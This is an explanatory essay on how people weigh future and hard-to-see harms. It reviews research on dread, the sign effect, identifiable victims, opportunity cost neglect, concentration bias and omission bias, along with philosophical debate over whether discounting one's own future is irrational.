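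The model predicts that people will choose to get brief, vivid harms over with quickly and to put off prolonged ones. People mostly dread the start of a harm, because they dwell less on its distant end, but a delay postpones all of it. A longer harm therefore gives them more reason to delay without adding much dread. Loewenstein gives the loss of a leg as an example of a harm that people will always defer.

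Anticipation affects gains differently. His students would pay more for a kiss from a film star in three days than for one immediately, presumably because they would enjoy looking forward to it. Hardisty and Weber reported 15 studies of feelings about future events in *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*. According to the summary in *Waiting is painful* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2022), people enjoy imagining a good event but dislike waiting for it, whereas they dislike both imagining and waiting for a bad one. So the feelings partly cancel out for gains, but for losses both give people a reason to act now. An earlier paper by Hardisty and Weber, *Kisses vs. Shocks* (2011), concluded that this explains part of the sign effect. Outside the laboratory, *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences* (2026) estimated these feelings from economic survey data and found that displeasure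 at the thought of future losses outweighs pleasure at the thought of equal gains.

Comparing past and future events can test whether dread contributes to the sign effect, the tendency to discount losses less steeply than gains, because people cannot dread an event that is already over. *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* (Molouki, Hardisty and Caruso, 2019) made this comparison in six studies with 1,077 people. The sign effect was stronger for future events, and the difference was tied to the emotions people reported while anticipating or remembering the events. Uncertainty about the future did not explain the difference, and neither did loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases.

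Loss aversion is the most obvious rival explanation. People discount large gains less than small ones, so if a $100 loss feels like a large amount, they might discount it less for that reason alone. But Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024) point out in *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus* that people do not discount large losses less than small ones. Studies have found either no difference or steeper discounting of large losses.

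Patt and colleagues also tested whether people need to picture the wait to take dread into account. They studied six people with amnesia caused by brain damage, who have great difficulty imagining future scenes. These patients showed a sign effect about as large as that of 14 healthy people. If dread is the cause, people can apparently allow for it using what they know about themselves, without imagining the wait. With so few patients, though, the study could have missed a small or moderate reduction in the effect.

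### Why the same people cancel the dentist

The β, δ model implies that people will put off an immediate cost. It can explain why someone would rather lose $500 today than $500 next year only if β × δ is above 1 for losses. This preference is common. Sun and colleagues asked 329 college students to choose between losing a sum now and losing the same sum after a delay of between three days and a year. The students took the immediate loss in 41 percent of these choices, but when the questions were about gains, they chose to wait only 4.9 percent of the time.

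The dentist example fits the questionnaire evidence especially poorly. The patient faced a smaller harm now or a larger one later, and in questionnaires people usually choose the smaller harm now. Mansell and colleagues gave nearly 7,000 people 17 choices between a sum today and a sum in three months. On average, people chose the more patient option 13.7 times when both sums were losses, such as paying $50 today or $100 later, and 10.3 times when both were gains.

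People might say they would rather get pain over with but choose differently when the pain is real. Story, Vlaev and colleagues tested this in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (2013), using real electric shocks to the back of the hand, up to about 15 minutes away. The larger number of shocks came first in half of the choices and second in the other half, so people who cared only about the number would have picked the later option 50 percent of the time. The 33 participants picked it 29 percent of the time. Eight always took the earlier shocks, however many there were. Of the other 25, 12 generally preferred pain sooner, 4 preferred it later, 7 showed no preference about timing, and 2 changed direction as the delay grew. So most people do prefer to get real pain over with, at least for shocks a few minutes away.

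The evidence from real losses of money is weaker. Sun and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which Yates and Watts gave people money and then asked when they would like to lose it. They showed no preference for losing it early. Sun and colleagues suspect that losing money one has just been given does not feel like a loss, which is plausible but leaves the question open. People also put off credit card and mortgage payments, which often costs them money.

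The difference between monetary and other harms does not resolve the conflict either. Paying promptly can make financial sense, but people are even keener to get non-monetary harms over with. When Sun and colleagues asked 194 students about being stung by a hornet, looking foolish in front of classmates or being expelled from a club, about 60 percent or more chose to have each happen now. The Berkeley subjects, by contrast, put off copying Greek letters, a dull job that probably gave them little to dread. Some of the 29 percent who took on extra work when the day came may have wanted to get it out of the way.

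#### Small harms and large ones

The size of the loss explains more. Sun and colleagues told another 259 students that they would lose money and let them choose when within the next year. Of those losing 10 yuan, 46 percent wanted to lose it immediately, compared with 11 percent of those losing 10,000. Dread made up 40 percent of the reasons students wrote down for the smallest loss and 20 percent for the largest. Many of those facing the largest loss said they did not have the money yet.

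Physical pain followed a similar pattern. About 54 percent of students wanted to have a pain like an injection immediately rather than later, but only 27 percent wanted this for a pain like having a tooth pulled. The pattern was not perfectly regular, since slightly more wanted an immediate scald than an immediate hornet sting, which they rated as less painful. As the pain got worse, more of the reasons students gave amounted to simply not wanting it. Hardisty suggests an explanation for both results, which is that the wish to get something over with does not grow in proportion to the harm, so other considerations outweigh it when the harm is large.

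#### A date that can move

Loewenstein noticed that people put off the dentist for as long as they can, but when a card arrives urging a visit, they typically ask for the first available appointment. His model explains both choices. Discounting makes a pain in the remote future look small, and people feel little dread while it is far away. An appointment next month is worse, because the pain is still close and there are weeks of dread before it. Someone free to choose any date will therefore pick a remote one, or none. If they can no longer put the visit off that long, the earliest appointment is best because it leaves the least time for dread.

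The evidence for this explanation is mostly everyday observation. Two of the people who received real shocks did switch in this way, preferring both immediate pain and later pain to pain soon. For most of the others, dread kept growing with the delay, though more and more slowly. Fifteen minutes may be too short a delay for discounting to outweigh dread.

Dread may even encourage a dental patient to cancel. Cancelling can bring immediate relief, because the treatment is vivid and has a date, while the toothache it would prevent is vague and may never happen. This would explain why people who accept a smaller loss on a questionnaire refuse the smaller pain in life. None of the experiments tested this explanation, because participants could not avoid the harm and could end their dread only by going through with it.

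Going to the dentist promptly is weak evidence of dread. *Social discounting of pain* points out that people also bring an appointment forward because a tooth is getting worse, or accept pain early because it comes with a benefit.

#### Cigarettes and chocolate

Many of the future harms that people are thought to neglect come with a pleasure. To reproduce this, Mansell and colleagues had some people choose between receiving $25 today but paying $100 in three months, and paying $25 today. These people made the patient choice, paying today, 13.5 times out of 17, almost as often as people choosing between two losses. When the patient choice instead meant paying now to gain later, as with exercise, people made it 11.3 times. Combining a gain today with a loss later does not by itself make people careless about the loss.

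The researchers also asked about 17 habits, including smoking, saving and dental cleaning, and choices about losses predicted them no better than choices about gains. For the share of income that people saved, the correlation was 0.13 with choices about gains and 0.03 with choices about losses. People who are careful about a hypothetical bill are evidently not much more careful elsewhere. A cigarette tempts people in a way that $25 does not. A smoker might not discount future lung disease at all and still light up, because the craving at that moment outweighs it.

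### Do people neglect future harm?

People do not generally neglect future harms to themselves. In Hardisty and Weber's first two studies, people gave a harm that was certain to happen in a year between 88 and 101 percent of its present weight on average. In the third study, which included longer delays, people considered 28 days of dirtier air starting now to be as bad as 34 days starting in a year or 58 days starting in ten. They discounted the harm substantially at ten years, but still gave it about half its present weight.

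The claim fits better when a harm has no fixed date, when people can avoid thinking about it by doing nothing, or when something pleasant comes first. Most of the harms in these studies were also easy to picture and would affect the person choosing, unlike harms that are invisible or spread thinly over many people.

People can also give a future harm too much weight. In the shock experiment, participants chose more shocks in about a third of choices, mostly to avoid waiting. *Hyperopic Loss Aversion* describes a similar problem with gambles that could bring either a gain or a loss. Delaying the payments made these gambles less attractive but did not change how people valued gambles with only gains or only losses.

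The weight people give to a future harm is also not fixed. Story and colleagues found that people were less eager to hurry their shocks when the screen presented the outcome as relief from a higher number of shocks. Sun and colleagues had students copy out two descriptions of waiting for a tooth extraction without anaesthetic, one expressing dread and the other expressing gratitude for the days still to enjoy. Students who copied the description of dread first were more inclined to get other bad events over with, and the difference was significant for three of the five events tested, including losing 100 yuan.

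## Do people give less weight to harms they cannot see?

Soot from a city's traffic will kill some of its residents over the coming decades. A council that neglects this harm may simply be discounting it because most of it lies in the future. But the harm is also hard to see, for four reasons unrelated to when it occurs. Nobody knows who the victims will be. Much of the loss consists of benefits that never arrive, such as the years of good health that cleaner air would have brought. The damage is spread thinly across millions of people and thousands of days. And the harm continues through the council's inaction.

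Each of these can occur without any delay.

| Why the harm is hard to see | In air pollution | With no delay |
|---|---|---|
| The victim is unknown | Nobody can say whose heart attack the soot will cause | A gas leak will kill one of a street's residents tonight |
| It is a forgone benefit | Residents miss years of good health | $15 spent on a film can't buy lunch the same day |
| It falls thinly | Each resident loses a little on each of many days | A shop overcharges a million customers by a cent today |
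| It follows from not acting | The council never restricts traffic | A diner watches a friend order a dish that will make him ill, and keeps quiet |

A harm can also be delayed without having most of these features. Someone with a painful operation booked for next March faces a future harm that is definite, concentrated and their own. To find out whether any of the four features matters in itself, researchers have to vary it while keeping the timing the same.

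### Victims without names

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), an essay on the value of preventing deaths, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the death of a particular person stirs up anxiety, guilt and awe, and that most of this "disappears when we deal with statistical death". An identified victim is a particular known person, and a statistical victim is an unknown member of a group in which someone will come to harm. The standard example of an identified victim is Jessica McClure, a small child who fell down a well in Texas in 1987 and for whose rescue the public sent more than $700,000. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, point out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

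In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) considered four reasons why people might care more about an identified victim, such as a child in a well, than a statistical one. The child is more vivid. She is certain to suffer without help, whereas any given member of a large group probably won't. Her accident has already happened, which makes it easier to assign blame. She is also the whole group at risk, so saving her saves 100 percent of it. Only the last explanation received strong support in their studies.

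Small and Loewenstein suspected that identity mattered too, and tested this without revealing anything about the victim. They gave students $10 each in tokens, then half of them drew a card that took the tokens away. Students who kept their money could share it with one of the losers, whom they would know only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Those who drew it before deciding gave $3.42 on average, while the others gave $2.12. The proportion giving nothing was similar in the two groups.

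The researchers then approached 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh with a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, describing four families who needed a home. People gave an average of $2.93 when the letter said the charity had already chosen a family, and $2.33 when it said the charity would choose one. The difference was barely statistically significant. In the laboratory study, the researchers assigned whole sessions to one version or the other, so a few unusually generous sessions could have affected its result.

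Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested a stronger contrast, between statistics and a single person. They paid 121 people at a university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave them an appeal from Save the Children. One version had statistics about hunger in Africa, and the other had a photograph and short description of one girl. Half of the participants first read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to numbers. Without the lesson, donations averaged $1.17 for the statistics and $2.83 for the girl. With the lesson, the gap narrowed because donations for the girl fell to $1.36, while donations for the statistics barely changed, at $1.26.

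Small and colleagues concluded that sympathy drives gifts to identified victims and that deliberate thought suppresses it, but their questionnaire supports this only weakly. People who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Among people who were not given the lesson, however, feelings were more closely related to donations for those who read about the girl than for those who read the statistics.

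Larger studies have since failed to find the effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) tried to replicate the Save the Children result in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*. In the original study, identifying the victim accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in donations, after setting aside the effects of the lesson. FORRT's page on *Sympathy and callousness*, part of a public atlas of replications, gives the new figure as 0.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.0 to 0.3 percent, the top of which is about a twentieth of the original figure.

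Maier and colleagues also reanalysed a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, which had pooled 41 effects and found a weak correlation of 0.05 between victim identification and helping. One study in that set had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. The reanalysis found signs of publication bias and estimated the true correlation at 0.002, too small to matter to charities.

In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower claim, that identifying victims increases generosity only when there is a single victim. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had found this with Israeli students in 2005. Majumder and Tai's team asked 2,003 Americans to imagine that they had just earned $5 and to say how much of it they would give towards an expensive drug for either one sick child or eight. Some participants saw the children's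 names, ages and photographs. Neither identification nor the number of children affected what people offered, and there was no sign of the combined effect that Kogut and Ritov had reported.

The study could have missed a small difference because no money changed hands and many people offered the full $5. Participants did offer less to named Russian children than to named American children, however, so the study could detect some differences.

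Identifying victims may still affect how people feel. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants in which identification changed emotional reactions but not donations. Schelling could therefore be right about the emotions even if they don't lead people to give more. The effect may also depend on the details of the appeal. In an online game that collected 2.7 million choices about whom to help, it often reversed from one scenario to another. Bekkers (2026), in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions*, cautions that the players chose to take part and that nearly all of the choices were hypothetical.

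All of these studies concern helping, mostly through charity, and none tests whether a factory manager would expose strangers to a risk that he would never impose on someone he knew. The two replications also did not repeat the comparison between a family already chosen and one still to be chosen. That comparison is closer to the case of pollution, where chance has yet to determine the victims.

People can treat the two kinds of victim alike and still give both too little weight. Majumder and colleagues note that their participants offered no more to save eight children than to save one, which is odd in itself.

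### Benefits that never arrive

Anyone who spends $15 on a film gives up whatever else the $15 could have bought. Economists call the best of these alternatives the opportunity cost. Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues argued in *Opportunity cost neglect* (2009) that buyers often don't think of it unless something prompts them.

In their first experiment, people decided whether to buy a DVD for $14.99. For half of them, the option not to buy included a reminder that they could keep the money for other purchases. Almost everyone knows this, so the reminder should have made no difference to people who were already thinking about the alternatives. But the proportion willing to buy fell from 75 to 55 percent. In a second experiment, a similar reminder reduced it from 73 to 37 percent.

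Later studies found a much smaller effect. In *Opportunity cost neglect*, Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2025) pooled 39 experiments with 12,093 participants. On average, the reminder reduced the odds of choosing the main option by about a third (an odds ratio of 1.48, or 0.22 standard deviations). The 2009 experiments were outliers, and without them the reduction was about a quarter (an odds ratio of 1.34, or 0.16 standard deviations). For the DVD, that would mean a fall from 75 percent to 69. The full set of studies also showed signs of publication bias, but these were no longer significant without the 2009 experiments.

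None of the five experiments in *Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor* supported the idea that people on low incomes are better at considering opportunity costs because they constantly have to make trade-offs. The experiments involved 2,325 people and products costing from $8.50 to about $250.

Decisions about public money are more relevant than shopping to harms like air pollution. The average effect in these decisions was slightly smaller than for shopping, although Maguire and colleagues had expected more neglect because officials and voters are not spending their own money. A study of health care rationing found no effect, one of health programmes found a moderate effect, and one of criminal sentencing found quite a large effect when participants saw what the punishment would cost. There are too few studies to say which result is typical.

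Nearly all of these choices were hypothetical, and more than half of the experiments involved consumer goods. The reminder also adds an attractive phrase to one option, which could make that option more appealing even to someone who had already considered the alternatives. If so, the studies overstate how much people neglect alternatives.

In one of the pooled studies, Daniel Read, Christopher Olivola and David Hardisty (2017) asked people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Reminding them that taking the money soon meant getting nothing later made them more patient, whereas reminding them that waiting meant getting nothing now had little effect. People seem to notice without prompting what they lose by waiting, but can overlook the larger sum they give up by taking the money soon. Some apparent discounting may therefore be a failure to notice the later benefit at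 all.

How someone describes an unseen loss could also matter. Because of the sign effect, people would probably discount next year's dirty air less if they thought of it as a harm rather than as missing clean air.

### Eight days of work and one dinner

A harm can also escape notice because it comes in small pieces. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Ádám Szeidl proposed in 2013 that people focus on the dates on which their options differ most. Their model multiplies the difference on each date, after any discounting, by a weight that rises with the size of the difference.

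Suppose the weight on each date is 1 + Δ/20, where Δ is the difference between the options on that date. Someone who doesn't discount at all can have 10 units of pleasure today in return for 12 units of harm later. If all the harm falls on one day, the pleasure counts as 10 × 1.5 = 15 and the harm as 12 × 1.6 = 19.2, so the person refuses. If the same 12 units of harm are spread over 12 days, 1 unit a day, they count as only 12 × 1.05 = 12.6, so the person accepts.

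Dertwinkel-Kalt, Gerhardt and colleagues (2021), in *Concentration Bias in Intertemporal Choice*, tested this with tedious tasks on eight workdays and a restaurant voucher that could be used only on a single later day. They first asked 100 people, separately for each workday, how many extra tasks they would do that day to raise the voucher's value by a given amount. They then combined the eight bargains into one package, with extra work on all eight days in return for the total increase in the voucher's value, and asked how many more or fewer tasks per day people would do than they had first stated.

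When the work and the dinner were offered as a package, people were willing to do 22.4 percent more work than their earlier answers implied. Neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting can explain the difference, because those answers already reflected how much each person discounted the work on each day and the dinner at the end. The researchers call this concentration bias, because the single dinner outweighed work that was spread over many days.

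Part of the effect came from how the voucher was presented. When the researchers showed it as a sum of several parts instead of one amount, the excess fell to 7.5 percent, so about two thirds of the bias disappeared without any change in what people would do or receive. When the reward was a charitable donation instead of a meal, the excess was 13.5 percent. Unstable preferences probably do not explain the bias, since people who faced the same kind of choice twice gave nearly the same answers.

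A separate experiment with 461 people compared single payments with payments split over several dates. The bias grew from 2.6 percent with two dates to 6.6 percent with four and 8.1 percent with eight.

Concentration bias is easy to mistake for present bias. Going to the gym is a nuisance on one day, while skipping it slightly worsens health on many later days, so a person who overlooks small, scattered harms will stay at home even with a β of 1. Similarly, the dental patient's toothache may count for less if it comes as a dull ache over several months than if it comes as one terrible night. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why studies of everyday behaviour tend to find more present bias than laboratory studies, which usually compare only two dates.

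But the bias can also make people too patient. In the voucher experiment, the work was spread out and came first, and people took on too much of it for the sake of a later reward. Someone might likewise work late every night of the year for a December bonus that isn't worth it.

The findings come from one team. Deer, Ellingsrud and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis on the original data and obtained almost identical results. A calculation error is therefore unlikely, but they did not test whether a new group of people would behave the same way.

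The experiments also spread costs over dates rather than people. For harm spread over people, the closest evidence is that people respond more to proportions than to absolute numbers. Small and colleagues write that ten deaths in a community of 200 cause great concern, while ten deaths among many millions seem like a drop in the bucket. This may be one reason pollution causes less alarm than a factory explosion with the same death toll. But a risk of death spread over a population still kills particular people, which is quite different from a harm that leaves each person almost unaffected.

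### Harm by doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm from inaction as less serious than equal harm from action. In an experiment by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990), people imagined that a child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill the child. Anyone concerned only with the child's survival should accept any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000. Many people set a much lower limit, and reluctant participants would accept a risk of only about 5 in 10,000 on average. Delay does not obviously affect this choice, because the child could die soon in either case.

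Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) disputed this conclusion. In their questionnaires, a clear majority of both students and other adults chose to vaccinate when the two risks were balanced. Connolly and Reb attributed some of the apparent reluctance to how earlier researchers had asked the question. They found that the choice depended more on anticipated regret, which led some people to favour the vaccine and others to oppose it.

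The evidence is better for moral judgement. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) wrote a story about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows which salad dressing will make him ill. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders it unprompted. The player wants the same result in both, yet many people judged him more harshly for the recommendation. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the study with 313 people, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the recommendation as more immoral than the silence by just under half a standard deviation. They also thought that the player who recommended the dressing had done more to cause the illness and had intended it more. So they may have been judging his character and his role in the outcome, without thinking the illness itself was less bad when he stayed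 silent.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, and it remained after most corrections for publication bias.

A council can therefore expect less blame for leaving traffic alone than for approving a new source of equally deadly fumes. This gives it a reason to do nothing about traffic even if its members care equally about both sets of deaths.

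### Which of the four has the best support

Opportunity cost neglect has the strongest evidence. The effect is small, but the evidence comes from dozens of experiments by several teams, and the effect remains when the most striking results are left out. Its main weakness as an explanation of how people treat unseen harm is that participants were usually giving up another purchase.

Omission bias comes second. It is probably larger, and an independent team has replicated it, but its size is much less certain and the clearest findings are about blame. Concentration bias is third, although its experiment is the best designed for ruling out discounting. It would rank higher if another team replicated the result with new participants.

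The evidence is weakest for unknown victims, although Schelling's idea about them is the most famous of the four. The best current estimate is that identifying the victim makes no difference to charitable giving. Whether it affects decisions that expose other people to risk is still an open question.

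## Is it a mistake to give less weight to harm because it comes later?

Most philosophers have thought it a mistake for people to care less about their own pain merely because it will come later. Most economists accept this as long as people discount at a constant rate. Both views concern harm to oneself, so discounting harm to other people, such as deaths from soot in a city decades from now, needs a different defence.

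The dispute is about pure time preference, which excludes discounting for risk, interest or growing wealth. Suppose the dental patient is certain that 10 units of discomfort today would prevent 12 units of pain later. People disagree about whether the patient may still count the 12 units as 9 because they come later.

### Equal concern for every part of a life

Temporal neutrality is the view that people should give the same weight to their own wellbeing whenever it comes. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, agreed that a "mere difference of location in time" is not a rational reason to care more or less about something. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* calls this a rare point of agreement between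 leading Kantian and utilitarian philosophers.

Sidgwick and Rawls were stating a conviction more than arguing for it. Greene and Sullivan (2015), in *Against Time Bias*, made the case in more detail, and Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, later restated it. Their target is near bias, the preference for pleasures to come soon and pains to come late. In outline, the argument is:

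1. A near-biased person sometimes prefers a life that they themselves expect to be worse overall.
2. They prefer it at least partly because one experience is nearer than another.
3. How near an experience is makes no difference to how good or bad it is to live through.
4. It is irrational to prefer a worse life for oneself on a ground that makes no such difference.

The patient who cancels fits the first two steps, having accepted 12 units of pain to avoid 10 because the 10 were due that morning. The third step is hard to deny, since a drill hurts as much in June as in May. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, which covers only arbitrary preferences that leave a person worse off. It doesn't apply to someone who would rather see an opera this month than see the same one next month, because that preference is harmless, and there is nothing irrational about it.

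Older writers thought that people who discount their own future must be making some error. *Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed, 2018) recounts that Plato compared it to confusing what is far away with what is small. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed a "faulty telescopic faculty". In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a man, Proximus, whom neither explanation fits. Proximus knows the facts and thinks clearly, but he cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer. If he is irrational, the fault must lie in what he cares about.

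David Hume denied that reason can criticise anyone for giving less weight to harm because it comes later. The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, a series of posts about a book by the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman. He says that preferring a present pleasure solely because it is present is contrary to reason, and that the rational discount rate for utility is zero. He adds that people who discounted at that rate would not starve. They would still have good reason to eat today, because a second dinner tomorrow is worth less than a first one tonight.

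Greene accepts that the whole debate depends on whether anyone can ever criticise the content of a preference. Some preferences do seem open to criticism. He borrows the example of someone who chooses a fish and chip shop because it carries a higher risk of food poisoning, and who has no other reason for the choice. If that preference is irrational, near bias could be irrational too. Greene also suspects that near bias evolved as a rough way of judging probabilities, because later rewards are less likely to arrive. If so, the bias is no guide to how much a later pain matters once that pain is certain.

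Greene and Sullivan argue that anyone who rejects near bias should also reject the preference for pain to be in the past. Most people have this preference, and would rather hear that they had a long and painful operation yesterday than that a short one is due this afternoon. Few philosophers object to it. A reader who is certain that relief at a finished operation is reasonable can therefore use the same argument to conclude that time may matter after all. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* points out that critics have called the two preferences arbitrary in different ways, so it may be possible to reject one without the other. Podgorski (2024), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common-sense view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not.

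### Is the person who suffers later still you?

A 20-year-old smoker may feel that the 70-year-old who will have the lung disease is hardly the same person. Parfit thought this could be a good reason to care less about the disease, and the reason does not depend on the distance in time itself.

Parfit's argument uses two relations between a person now and the same person later. Connectedness is the number of direct psychological links between them, such as a memory of an event, an intention later carried out, or a lasting character trait. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. The smoker at 20 is strongly connected to the smoker at 21, who is strongly connected to the smoker at 22, and so on, so the 20-year-old is continuous with the 70-year-old even if few direct links remain. Parfit held that both relations give people reason to be specially concerned about their own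 future, and that it can be rational to care less when one of those reasons is weaker. Connectedness, unlike continuity, comes in degrees and nearly always weakens over longer periods, so he concluded that a person can rationally care less about their more distant future.

Rawls could accept all of this, because the lost connection to the later self, not the date, lowers the concern. If an illness were going to wipe out most of someone's memories next week, they could care less about harms after the loss than about harms before it, but care equally about all the harms after it.

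The argument does not justify present bias. The patient who will have the toothache in a few months shares nearly all of today's patient's memories, plans and traits. A β of 0.75 takes a quarter off the weight of a harm when it is delayed from today to tomorrow, although no measurable part of anyone's character disappears in that time.

Ahmed raises a different problem. Different kinds of connection probably fade at different rates, since people forget what they saw on the way to work within days but keep a temperament for decades. Suppose half a person's connections are fragile, with 50 percent surviving each year, and half are durable, with 95 percent surviving. Total connectedness then falls by 27.5 percent in the first year but by only about 5 percent in the eleventh. If concern falls in proportion to connectedness, the person discounts steeply over short delays and gently over long ones,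 the pattern that makes people reverse their plans.

Ahmed illustrates the harm this can do with a deliberately exaggerated example. On Monday, Alice values a unit of wellbeing on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. By Tuesday, with Wednesday only a day away, she values the Thursday unit at 0.2.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade (gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday) | 40 | 90 |
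| After Tuesday's trade (gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday) | 50 | 50 |

Each trade looks good to her when she makes it, but together they leave her worse off on both days. This happens even if she foresees the second offer. Someone who cared equally about both days would have accepted the first trade and refused the second.

Ahmed concludes that Parfit's reasons can support only a form of discounting that is arguably irrational. The example shows that acting on each day's level of concern is a bad policy, but not that Alice must care as much about a self with whom she will share almost nothing as about tomorrow's self. She could keep her unequal concern and look for a way to hold herself to Monday's plan.

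Replying to Caplan in *Present Bias and Time Preference*, Rizzo and Whitman take up the same idea. They argue that discounting the wellbeing of a distant future self is no more irrational than discounting a stranger's, which makes it a matter of ethical values. This comparison could work against anyone defending the smoker, because people may favour themselves over strangers but may not damage a stranger's lungs for the sake of a cigarette. The less the 70-year-old is the same person as the smoker, the more the smoking resembles an injury to someone else.

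### Impatience and inconsistency are separate faults

Someone who discounts exponentially, by half for every week of delay, would count 12 units of pain in ten weeks as about 0.01 units today. They would never book a dental appointment, but they would keep to every plan they did make, including ruinous ones. In Greene's example of early exercise, the exponential discounter never sets the alarm, while the hyperbolic discounter sets it and then ignores it.

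He distinguishes three views of what reason requires.

| | Cares equally about all dates | Steadily impatient | Present-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal neutrality | Rational | Irrational | Irrational |
| The usual view in economics | Rational | Rational | Irrational |
| Permissivism | Rational | Rational | Rational |

In the second part of the *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, Caplan takes the strictest view, that discounting the future purely because it is the future is irrational even when a person does it with perfect consistency. Rizzo and Whitman answer that hardly any economists agree with him. They instead question why the usual view singles out inconsistency. Their book cites an experiment by Berg and colleagues with 881 participants and 40 choices about payments over time. The inconsistent participants earned substantially more than the consistent ones, because the consistent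 ones were more steadily impatient.

Economists usually reply that inconsistent people can be exploited, as Alice was. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, builds the best case he can on this reply and then rejects it. He separates three conditions that earlier writers had run together:

- Stationarity: when someone ranks two dated outcomes on a single day, only the outcomes and the gap between them matter, however far off both are.
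- Consistency: the ranking stays the same as the dates approach.
- Invariance: the person would make the same choice between the same delays on any calendar date.

Anyone who meets two of these conditions must also meet the third. Exponential discounting depends on stationarity, but only inconsistent people can be exploited. The person from earlier who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, violates stationarity. If they still want the $110 once the 30 days have passed, they also violate invariance, but they haven't reversed their choice, so no one can exploit them.

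In a study in rural Nigeria that Callender describes, 43.4 percent of people were inconsistent, but only about half of them also violated stationarity. More people violated invariance than either stationarity or consistency. Those who were inconsistent without violating stationarity tended to be short of cash after an unexpected fall in income, which is a good reason to change a plan.

An economist who defends the exponential standard has to show that reason requires both consistency and invariance. Callender doubts that it requires either. An inconsistent person loses money only to a trader who knows when that person will change their mind and at what price, and few people ever meet such a trader. Tastes and information also change, and a driver who bought a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago would seem more strange than rational. Callender thinks the best support for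 invariance is the claim that dates are arbitrary, which he borrows from Sidgwick and Rawls.

Greene objects that if dates are arbitrary, the right discount rate is zero, so their arbitrariness does not support a steady rate above zero. Similarly, an anarchist's belief that all taxation is theft does not support a flat tax. In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender later derived stationarity from a more precise form of neutrality, though he disputes that argument too.

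So Callender and Greene reach the same verdict on the economists' position for different reasons. If two people can rationally discount at different rates, it is hard to see why one person can't rationally change rates. But Callender concedes that it is right to keep to a plan when little changes in the meantime, as between setting an alarm at night and hearing it in the morning. Little usually changes in the month between booking a dentist appointment and going to it, so that case is closer to the alarm than to the decade in the orange car example.

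Caplan finds it damning that people change their minds predictably. Rizzo and Whitman reply that people are still negotiating between a desire to indulge and a desire to wait, and that they can learn from a broken plan, as when a dieter who fails with one method learns to try another. They allow that someone who keeps making and breaking the same plan may be failing to learn, though they think research on time preference has not shown this, with addiction as a possible exception. The naive patient who rebooks every month, each time expecting to go, would be an example of this failure to learn.

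#### Can anyone separate time from what comes with it?

Callender shares one further objection with Rizzo and Whitman, and it applies to neutrality as well. As time passes, people always age, change and come closer to death. Callender says that his age affects whether a new roof or another child is worth having, and that a being for whom time brought no such changes would be too unlike us to serve as a model. Rizzo and Whitman add that people trade meals, films and evenings with friends rather than abstract units of utility, and that measured time preference always includes some of the doubts and changes that come with waiting.

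The point is serious for researchers, who can't be sure that any measured discount rate reflects nearness alone, but it is weaker as a defence of near bias. Greene answers that nearness can be a bad reason for a preference even when it isn't the only reason. The customer who wants food poisoning is still unreasonable if he also likes the shop's low prices. People can also compare near and later harms without a notion of abstract utility. A patient can ask whether the same injection would be less unpleasant next Tuesday than today, and usually it wouldn't be.

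Much apparent impatience is consistent with temporal neutrality. Callender cites work suggesting that steep hyperbolic discounting may serve people best when early death is common, meals are scarce and they have no safe place to live. Temporal neutrality allows people to account for these risks. Callender concludes that policymakers should address why people live in such conditions before trying to correct their time preferences.

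Neutrality also implies that giving the present too little weight is a mistake. Callender mentions South Korea's long working week as a sign that a society can postpone happiness too much. Caplan thinks excessive discounting is the more common fault, but guesses that 10 to 15 percent of adults are so focused on the future that they fail to enjoy their lives.

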